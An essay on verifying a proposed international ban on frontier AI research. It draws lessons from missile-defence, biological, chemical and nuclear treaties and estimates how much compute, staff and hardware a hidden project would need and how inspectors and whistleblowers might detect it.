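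Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and they leave out any secret that has never leaked. DeepSeek may also have had help, since OpenAI has accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Still, the release of o1 revealed to competitors that a secret method worked, as the bombing of Hiroshima had on a larger scale. OpenAI did not share the method, but competitors could see from the product that models could improve greatly by learning to reason at length, so they knew roughly where to look. AI systems that do research will probably shorten the interval further by making methods easier to rediscover.

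A few months of secrecy can be very useful when defenders can use the time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new encryption standards by mid-2027. A halt to AI that might last decades would require far longer secrecy, in many countries, among people who often consider publishing part of their job.

As Judge Warren pointed out, a reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium or enriched uranium to build a bomb. Governments could guard those materials, which gave nuclear secrecy a great advantage. The equivalent for AI is a large stock of advanced chips, but the methods a government would most want to suppress are the ones that reduce the number of chips needed.

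## Why have arms control treaties seldom banned research itself?

Governments have banned whole classes of weapons by treaty but have usually left the research behind those weapons legal. Negotiators doubted that anyone could check what happened inside a laboratory, and governments often wanted to continue the research themselves. Both reasons could apply to AI, though AI also depends on hardware that is much easier to monitor than laboratory work.

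### Missile defence

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nearly all defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Each country deterred the other by being able to strike back after an attack, and a working defence would have weakened that threat. The treaty let each side keep two small defensive sites, later reduced to one. Article V was stricter about systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, which the parties agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" at all.

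Article V of the ABM Treaty does not mention research, so it leaves open where research ends and development begins. *The ABM Treaty and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Chayes, 1985) quotes a formal statement that Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, made to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1972. Smith said both sides understood the ban to begin when a component moved from the laboratory to field testing. An important reason, he said, was that laboratory testing "would pose problems for verification by national technical means". These means are a state's own intelligence tools, such as satellites, and the treaty did not provide for inspectors as well.

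Chayes, a Harvard law professor, drew a rough working rule from this: an activity was development or testing if a satellite could see it, and research if it took place out of sight in a laboratory. Apart from concerns about verification, both governments wanted to keep studying missile defence, and the United States already had a secret programme on lasers.

The treaty did restrict the spread of some knowledge. According to NTI's summary, the parties agreed not to give other countries technical descriptions or blueprints of the banned systems. This restriction was much narrower than the draft AI treaty's limits on publishing and teaching, because it covered designs for particular weapons and not the underlying science.

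Leaving laboratories alone was fairly safe because a national missile defence also needed huge radars, which took years to build in plain view. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edges. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

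### The dispute over missile defence research

In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. His administration called it a research programme. Chayes doubted that a $27 billion effort to achieve what the treaty prohibited could be called research.

Two experiments show how much room the ABM Treaty's wording left for testing. Talon Gold combined a laser on the ground with a mirror in space and a pointing telescope. The treaty restricted "components" of a missile defence and listed interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, so lawyers could argue that the parts of Talon Gold were not components. In the Homing Overlay Experiment, the army modified an old Minuteman missile to hit an incoming one. The treaty forbade giving missiles that ability unless they were ABM interceptors. The administration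 argued that the modified Minuteman had become an ABM interceptor, which it could legally test.

In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, said on television that the ABM Treaty permitted the development and testing of missile defences. His colleagues justified this by arguing that the treaty did not restrict new technologies in the same way as old ones. Their argument depended on the phrase "currently consisting of" in Article II, which defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles and then listed interceptors, launchers and radars. These had traditionally been read as examples from 1972 of a much broader category, but on the new reading the list was complete, so a laser in space fell outside Article V.

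Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, found the phrase ambiguous but thought that the treaty's unlimited duration and its purpose favoured the traditional reading. John Rhinelander, the American negotiators' former legal adviser, pointed out that in 1972 the Soviet strength lay in existing technology and the American strength in new inventions. The new reading therefore implied that Moscow had accepted a permanent ban on its own strength while leaving the Americans free to develop theirs, which seems a decisive objection. Five days after McFarlane's announcement, the administration settled on an odd compromise, calling the new reading correct but promising to follow the traditional one. From 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the traditional reading.

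People disagreed about how much the narrow reading held back research. De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, reports that the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky saw no significant obstacle to a sound programme. A panel of the American Physical Society, on which Panofsky had served, thought scientists needed at least ten more years of research to judge whether the defences could work. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argued that several important projects needed long planning, which could start only if the government adopted the broad reading.

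In March 1985, Soviet negotiators sought a comprehensive ban on "space-strike arms" that included research, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev asked for less, offering very deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States kept space-based defences in the laboratory for ten years. In the American record of the talks, published by the National Security Archive, he stressed that research and testing inside laboratories could continue.

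Reagan refused. George Shultz, the secretary of state, said the limit would prevent the programme from proceeding "at all forcefully", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. Politburo notes described by the National Security Archive show that two weeks later Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's wording on research, but by then it was too late for a deal. A disagreement about where research could take place had helped prevent some of the largest nuclear cuts ever discussed. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, and neither country built a national missile defence while it was in force.

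### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or keep types and quantities of germs and toxins that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A British draft of 1969 would also have banned research aimed at producing biological weapons, but the text that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 omitted this ban.

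The Biological Weapons Convention's ban has to depend on purpose to allow medical research, because people who want to make an anthrax vaccine have to grow anthrax. Outsiders cannot easily check intentions, and the convention created no inspectors to try. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation set up in the early 1970s that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people. Its weapons work included germs that resisted antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and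 foreign experts argued for years about whether that was true.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts denied that the work was offensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

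The convention's members then spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defences against germ weapons. The first objection was reasonable, since the same fermenters can make a vaccine or a weapon. But the protocol could still have made cheating harder, and its collapse left the convention without routine inspections.

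That September, the *New York Times* reported on secret American research into germ weapons. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment. Officials said, plausibly, that they were studying threats in order to defend against them. But if American inspectors had found the same projects in Russia, they would probably have suspected a violation.

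### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also uses a purpose test but has inspectors. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, chlorine is legal in a water treatment plant but illegal in a bomb. The rule also covers toxic chemicals that have not been invented yet.

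Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention use three lists of chemicals to decide where to concentrate. The strictest list covers substances such as sarin and VX, which have few peaceful uses. A country may hold at most one tonne of these in total, and only for permitted purposes. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it. If 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, 100 grams is in theory 10,000 lethal doses. Negotiators could accept that because an army needs tonnes. Syria, for example, eventually declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material. A similar allowance would make less sense for AI methods, because a method has no quantity to limit and one copy is as useful as a thousand.

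Lists also go out of date. Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks late in the Cold War, but members added them to the strictest list only after a 2018 attack in the English city of Salisbury. The change took effect in 2020. The purpose test already banned using Novichoks as weapons, but before the change countries did not have to declare them by name.

By June 2014, inspectors had made more than 5,500 visits in over 80 countries under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the American Chemical Society. These were cooperative visits to check what governments had declared. Article IX of the convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected undeclared site in another member country, which the host cannot refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this right.

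For years, the United States accused Iran of violations but did not request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It didn't request one in Syria either. In April 2018, after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, American, British and French forces struck three Syrian sites, including a research centre at Barzah where inspectors had observed no prohibited activity the previous November. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead.

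Governments have reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. An inspection that finds nothing could make a guilty country look innocent, the request could reveal how the accuser got its information, and the accused country could demand to inspect the accuser in return. Even a successful request may come too late, because the host has up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country before it must let them inside the site. The draft AI treaty also relies on challenge inspections, but a research team could delete its files in minutes, whereas chemical traces may survive a hurried clean-up.

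In 2020 the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention found that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons in March 2017. Its council then voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities, as Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports. Al-Bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes dilemma* (2020) reports that Syria missed the deadline. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme, though Syria had declared fewer than 30.

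### Nuclear research that governments must declare

Until the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked that countries were not diverting the nuclear material they had declared. Iraq passed those checks while it secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors discovered how much they had missed after the 1991 Gulf War.

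The agency responded in 1997 with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, now in force in more than 140 countries. Governments that accept it must report the location and general nature of any nuclear fuel cycle research they fund, authorise or control, even if the research involves no nuclear material. They must also make every reasonable effort to report some private research, such as work on enrichment. The protocol covers the development of processes and equipment but exempts theoretical and basic science.

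The Additional Protocol does not ban any of this research. A laboratory can test a centrifuge without uranium as long as the government reports the work. This requirement lets inspectors who find an undeclared project ask why it was not reported, without first having to prove that anyone meant to build a bomb.

South Korea shows how this can help. The protocol took effect there in February 2004. That August, the government told the IAEA that scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%, close to the level usual in weapons. It said it had learned of the experiments while preparing its first declaration. The older rules already required South Korea to report them because they involved uranium, but nobody had. The protocol seems to have helped mainly by making the government question its own scientists.

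Some agreements have gone further and banned research, usually in countries with little power to refuse. In 1946 the Allies occupying Germany prohibited applied nuclear physics and several other fields. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran promised not to use computer models to simulate nuclear explosions. This may be the closest precedent for a ban on AI research, because it restricted calculations rather than materials. In 2017 the head of the IAEA said that the agency had limited tools for checking this part of the deal. Iran had promised to make declarations and give inspectors access for other parts, but not for this one.

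### How the four agreements compare

| Agreement | What it bans | What outsiders can observe | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Most missile defences, from field testing onwards | Large radars and outdoor tests | Laboratory work, which was legal |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Germs and toxins without a peaceful purpose | Buildings and outbreaks, but rarely intentions | The scale of Biopreparat until 1989 |
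| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxic chemicals without a permitted purpose | Declared stocks and factories, and chemical traces | Much of Syria's programme |
| Additional Protocol | Nothing, but requires declarations | Declared research sites and traces of nuclear material | Undeclared work in countries outside it |

The ABM Treaty's record looks best partly because it restricted the least. It permitted everything people could do in secret, so it was hard to violate secretly. The Biological Weapons Convention had a much more ambitious ban but no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it for nearly two decades.

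### Is AI research unverifiable?

Like biology research, AI research can be done on a small scale and can be hard to distinguish from harmless work. A team can test a new training method on a few chips, using the same skills and software as a team working on medical images. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes because its only easily visible inputs are data centres and chips, and it needs relatively few of them.

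Large-scale AI development is closer to nuclear work because it needs scarce hardware that uses a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues depend on this to make their cap on training practical to verify. For research, their treaty relies more on interviews and whistleblowers, the kind of source that exposed Biopreparat.

AI also has features that neither comparison captures. An inspector with access to a team's code can see exactly what an experiment did, while an inspector who finds a vat of anthrax learns little about its intended use. But a deleted program may leave no trace on the chip that ran it, whereas inspectors can find uranium particles on a wall years after the work stopped.

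A secret AI project could be hard to notice even though the field has few experts. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier AI. Biopreparat may have employed that many people in one country, yet no senior insider defected for more than fifteen years. A closed state with loyal staff could probably hide a much smaller AI project, at least for a while. Hiding one would be harder in a country where researchers change employers often and can talk to journalists.

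Some AI research is therefore easier to verify than other research. Governments could probably detect a large training run but could easily miss a small experiment. If negotiators followed Smith's approach, they would treat the large run like a field test and leave the small experiment alone. China and the United States might find that easier to accept, since both want to keep learning about AI, as the superpowers wanted to keep learning about missile defence.

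Supporters of a research ban can fairly reply that missile defence left more time to react. A country that made a laboratory breakthrough in 1972 still had to spend years building radars that its rival could photograph. An AI developer that makes a breakthrough may already have the data centre and could start a training run within weeks. How much this matters depends on chip controls. If inspectors already monitored every large cluster, a developer would have to smuggle or build another before using the discovery, which would restore some of the delay. But if the discovery made large clusters unnecessary, there might be no visible stage left to monitor.

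A rule like the Additional Protocol would be a compromise, requiring AI laboratories to declare certain research without banning it. The IAEA can exempt basic science because enriching uranium takes equipment as well as theory. In AI, however, a basic discovery about how models learn can become a better training method as soon as somebody writes the code, so an exemption for basic research might cover the work that worries the treaty's drafters.

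## How much forbidden research could be hidden?

A small group could probably hide a good deal of research into better training methods, because early experiments need few chips. Testing those methods at full scale is much harder to hide, and a state is most likely to be able to do so. AI systems that do research themselves will make hiding easier, since a project will need fewer people.

### The traces research leaves

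AI research uses chips, electricity, money and people, and it often ends in a publication. Large projects are conspicuous mainly because of their hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips that the draft treaty uses as its unit, at about 130 megawatts. It cites a 2023 estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Small clusters draw far less:

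| H100s | Electricity | Price in 2025 | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 kW | $250,000 | 37 days | 10 years |
| 16 | 21 kW | $500,000 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | $31 million | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | $310 million | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | $3.1 billion | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The prices are scaled up from Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for 16 chips and exclude buildings. The times assume that each chip can do 989 trillion operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Sixteen chips use about as much electricity as three electric cars charging at home. Neither the power bill nor the purchase would stand out at a university or a small company.

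Both publications and a lack of them can reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission and correctly inferred that there was a secret bomb project. A lack of publications would reveal less under an AI ban, because researchers who obeyed the ban would stop publishing too. Scher thinks some people might break a ban openly for ideological reasons, and they would be the easiest to find.

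### How much compute past discoveries took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pre-training that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had actually used. For each one he went back to the paper that introduced it, estimated the compute for every model trained in that paper, and added up the results. He also recorded the total speed of the hardware where he could. These are some examples from his list, with the time that 16 H100s would need:

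| Innovation | Purpose | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | The design behind today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 2 hours |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Runs part of the transformer faster | 6 × 10^20 | 27 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance model size against amount of data | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6 months |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2 years |

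About half of the 36 innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s can deliver in under four days. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. Nine took almost no compute, mostly because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and needed only short tests. One of those nine used hardware equal to nearly 500 H100s because it was about spreading training over many chips.

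Twenty-four of the 36 papers on Barnett's list used less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts under the draft treaty, and none reached the treaty's ceiling of 10^24. These totals cover every run in a paper, while the treaty's limits apply to single runs, so even more of the work would have escaped monitoring.

Recent discoveries took more compute, and seven of the eight from 2024 used over 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Leaving out innovations that took almost no compute, Barnett found that the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical discovery in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. But these figures measure what researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. Barnett expects that people short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

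Other gaps in the data make hiding look easier than it is. The papers mostly leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. If failures raised the total tenfold, a discovery listed at 10^21 FLOP would have taken 10^22, which is still only 18 days on 16 chips. Barnett also lacked hardware figures for 13 innovations, including ten of the twelve that used the most compute. The share that a small cluster could have managed is therefore probably lower than the share calculated from his hardware data.

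Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a ban on research. His finding supports the case for a ban but also shows why it would be hard to enforce. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

### The 16-chip allowance

The 16 H100-equivalents that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilization, and five years to perform 10^24. The drafters calculate shorter times because they assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format that runs twice as fast. On either calculation, secretly training a model above the ceiling with this many chips is impractical.

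The allowance is much less effective against research. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work together on a task, so ten people could not legally link their clusters to train one model. But research consists largely of separate experiments. Ten people could each run a different experiment on 16 chips and share their results afterwards, and their chips would arguably not count as a single cluster. Together they could do 10^23 FLOP of experiments on forbidden subjects in 18 days, using legal hardware.

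### Do ideas have to be proved at scale?

A promising result on a few chips still has to be scaled up to produce a better frontier model, and some of the best ideas look less impressive in small experiments. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, an older design called the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extrapolate that at the scale of 2023 models, an LSTM would have needed about 350 times as much compute as even an early transformer.

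Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing. They conclude that limits on compute could slow the discovery of such improvements as well as their use, because researchers would not know which modest-looking ideas to pursue. An earlier statistical analysis by Epoch AI found little sign that gains depended on scale in this way, but it used the results of existing models rather than controlled experiments.

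A small group might find another innovation like the transformer, but would probably miss an idea that helps only in large training runs. The transformer took very little compute to develop, and even an eightfold advantage is easy to see. The Chinchilla researchers, by contrast, had to train many models of different sizes because they were studying how training changes with scale.

DeepSeek shows that a company can do well with fewer and weaker chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while a version of Llama 3.1 that performed no better took 30.8 million. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. In any case, DeepSeek had far more hardware than a small group could hide, and three of its own methods on Barnett's list each took more than 10^23 FLOP.

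### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

If researchers can substitute for chips, a hidden project could make up for a small cluster with more or better staff. Otherwise, extra staff would mostly wait for experiments to finish. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this using 27 yearly observations of how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards compute as it became cheaper relative to salaries.

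Their two models gave opposite results. The first used total research compute and produced an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that chips and people replace each other easily. The second used the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run that this compute could support, and produced an elasticity of about zero, which means that they hardly replace each other.

The difference matters a great deal for hiding. Suppose a secret project has as many researchers as a frontier company but only 1% of the compute, and that the two inputs matter equally at the start. In the economists' standard formula, its research effort as a share of the company's is:

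**(½ × 0.01^r + ½)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity**

| Elasticity | Source | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, first model | 35% |
| 1 | Intermediate case | 10% |
| 0.7 | An estimate for American manufacturing | 4% |
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, second model | 1% |

(The figures for 1 and 0 are the values the formula approaches.)

The data cannot show which row is right. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they helped write, calls their findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. OpenAI evidently thought experiments were worth a lot of compute, but that does not show how well it could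 have managed with less.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that compute may matter less than sceptics think. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments at a given level of capability. The largest training runs also grew faster than the world's supply of chips over the previous decade, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible, yet progress did not slow. The note, which Forethought describes as rough, gives a 10–40% chance that automated research could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. But a hidden project would start with far fewer chips than a leading company.

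### How many people matter?

The number of people who could do forbidden research depends on whom one counts. Scher and colleagues give figures for several groups:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees at top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | 1 million |
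| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The first figure reflects a common belief in the field. The others count jobs, conference attendance or basic knowledge, which are poor measures of who could make a discovery. The attendance figures include many students and may count some people twice, while the figure of 5,000 leaves out academics and former employees. Scher's overall estimate of tens of thousands is a judgement about whom to count.

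Of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, 29 came from industry, which suggests watching companies first. But six of the seven from universities took less than 10^21 FLOP, so academic discoveries may be harder to notice.

Larger teams are harder to keep secret. If each member had an independent 1% chance a year of exposing the project, a team of five would have a 5% chance of exposure each year, and a team of 300 would have a 95% chance. In a closed state the chance per person may be much lower, as the long secrecy of the Soviet germ weapons programme suggests.

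A ban would also discourage people who might never be caught. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether people expect enforcement.

### When AI does the research

These counts assume that people do most of the research, which is becoming less true. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gathers some of the 2026 evidence. Anthropic staff reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither figure measures discoveries, and OpenAI's share may have started near zero. A more direct comparison is of decisions about what to do next in AI research, where Anthropic's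 Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

A secret project that uses AI systems as researchers needs to recruit fewer people, which leaves fewer who might report it. It can also copy these systems, starting from open-weight models that people have already downloaded. China may be only about 90 days behind the frontier, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their best models.

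The treaty's 16-chip allowance may be enough to run such a model. It permits up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, and the top open models take up about 1,000. Suppose a model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, and the chips run at 10% of their full speed. Then 16 H100s would produce about 20,000 tokens a second, enough for 400 agents writing 50 tokens a second each. The memory left after loading the model would probably limit the number to dozens, which is still a sizeable research group.

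Those agents and their experiments would have to share the same chips. The agents might also be better at small adjustments than at new ideas, as Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest. But small adjustments add up, and a hidden project could keep making them for years.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* roughly estimates that such a project could speed itself up without more chips only if research productivity rose by at least 15% for each point that models gain on a general index of capabilities. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity over a period when models gained 16 points, or about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. However, the productivity gain per point seems to be rising, so later models may cross the threshold.

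### Who could hide what?

Scher considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, an established organisation that inspectors already know, and academics or others with few resources.

#### A state

A state has the best chance of hiding enough chips to test its discoveries at scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. It estimates that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. It says a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide but does not rule one out. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find facilities of around 10,000 but are unsure whether they could find facilities of 1,000.

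Monitoring electricity use would narrow the search for hidden chips. A state might place them inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, but *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that a 2,000-chip cluster would draw 3.3 megawatts, and that this would be less than a fifth of the load at fewer than a thousand sites. A state could also generate its own power. The reactors on some aircraft carriers, for example, produce more than 100 megawatts.

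Even 1,000 hidden H100s would be enough to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a month. With 10,000, a state could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling, in about ten months. A state that hid its chips before the treaty took effect would not have to smuggle them later.

#### A known company

A company such as OpenAI already has the staff and chips for forbidden research, and the draft treaty would let it keep running existing models. With 100,000 declared H100s, it could perform 10^21 FLOP in about 25 seconds, using 0.03% of a day's capacity. Inspectors would not notice so small a share from the electricity bill, so they would need to know what the chips were doing.

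The company could therefore hide small experiments more easily than a large training run. It would still have many employees who might report it, and it would risk losing its legal business. Using a discovery would also be riskier than making it, because customers and rivals would notice if the company's models suddenly improved. The company might instead save a better method until the ban ended, which would make lifting the ban more dangerous.

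#### A small group

A few academics with 16 chips could repeat much of the work on Barnett's list and look for entirely different approaches to AI that need less compute. They could also give a downloaded model another 10^22 FLOP of training in 18 days. Training a model above the ceiling would take them at least about five years unless they found more chips, and they would struggle to tell which of their ideas worked at scale.

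To get much use from a major discovery about large-scale training, researchers working in secret would have to publish it, sell it or join someone with more hardware. Publishing would expose them but also spread the method. A private sale to a state with a hidden data centre might be worse, since the state could test the method within days and nobody else would know the method existed.

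## What could inspectors check?

Inspectors could learn much about what known laboratories do with known chips, although much of the technology needed is unfinished. They would depend mainly on spies and people willing to talk to find a secret project. Scher lists 28 mechanisms, grouped by target. Five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, could make violations less likely but are not verification in the usual sense.

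Scher thinks whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from staff would be straightforward to introduce, while checks on chips need research first. His descriptions suggest roughly this split for all 28:

| Target | Could start with existing methods | Needs technical development |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; search warrants and inspections; leaders' orders to comply; sting operations | Lie detection |
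| Declared organisations | Resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; monitoring of chip design tools; monitoring of chip factories; signed statements; registration of plans; review before publication; training for researchers; record-keeping; controlled workplaces | Automated code review; tests for unexplained gains in capability |
| Declared chips | None | Review of training runs for new methods; classification of inference; review of training data; classification of chip activity; limiting chips to approved models |
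| Limits on spread | Securing existing methods and data; securing models that can do AI research | Preventing the development of such models |

The list is long partly because nobody knows which methods would work. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on an earlier draft of the treaty, Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described the methods as "a kitchen sink approach".

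### Whistleblowers

Large AI projects have many potential whistleblowers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Builders, suppliers and accountants might also notice a hidden data centre. Whistleblowers can report things that no sensor can detect, such as the purpose of an experiment. An accusation proves little until somebody confirms it, but inspectors can use it to decide where to look.

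Article X of the draft treaty forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, cancels any contract that would silence them, and requires governments to offer them asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such protection for informants.

However, the article seems to contradict itself. It requires the treaty's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If a researcher reported a secret Chinese project, the technical body would have to send the report to Beijing. Even without a name, the details might identify someone on a small team. Negotiators could fix this by having the technical body withhold such reports from the accused government.

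Employees also need a safe way to talk to inspectors. Encrypted messages do not protect an employee whose office has cameras or whose computer is bugged. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to a building that inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the visits would not reveal who had talked. Employees could also check their company's declarations there, on a supervised computer with its screen hidden from both sides' representatives. An engineer might notice, for example, that the company had declared a language-model experiment as medical imaging.

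To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree beforehand on what inspectors could ask. Employees could describe a violation but could not hand over models, data or code. If inspectors pressed for more, employees could tell their company.

Rewards might encourage more people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The treaty's drafters mention payments as an option but warn that governments may see them as paying citizens to defect. Rewards could also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm a report independently.

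A determined state could defeat such a scheme with a small, loyal team whose members each know little about the whole project. It would not send them to meet inspectors, and might not let them travel abroad, where they could claim asylum. AI systems may also replace many of the people who could report a project, so Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training the systems to report violations themselves. Somebody could remove that training, and Baker and colleagues note that this person could then become a whistleblower, but the state might need only one loyal engineer to remove it.

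### Intelligence gathering

Intelligence agencies can look for a secret project without its government's cooperation. They can intercept messages, recruit informants, and trace payments for chips or staff. They could also run sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for an illegal project or as buyers of computing time. Agencies can watch a known group much more easily than they can find an unknown one.

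Article X relies heavily on this work. Under it, governments promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other national technical means, and not to deliberately hide activities from them. The article does not require governments to spy because the drafters expect them to do so in their own interest. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort.

Most other countries could not match those efforts. Baker and colleagues suggest that these countries could trust the United States and China to watch each other, because each would want to catch the other cheating. But this would fail if both cheated. In his talk, Scher worried that both governments might set aside some chips and a few top scientists before monitoring began. Each might then keep quiet about the other's project for fear of exposing its own.

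Sharing everything with the two leading powers also puts trade secrets at risk. A Brazilian company's declarations would reach both governments, although Article X includes a promise to protect commercial information.

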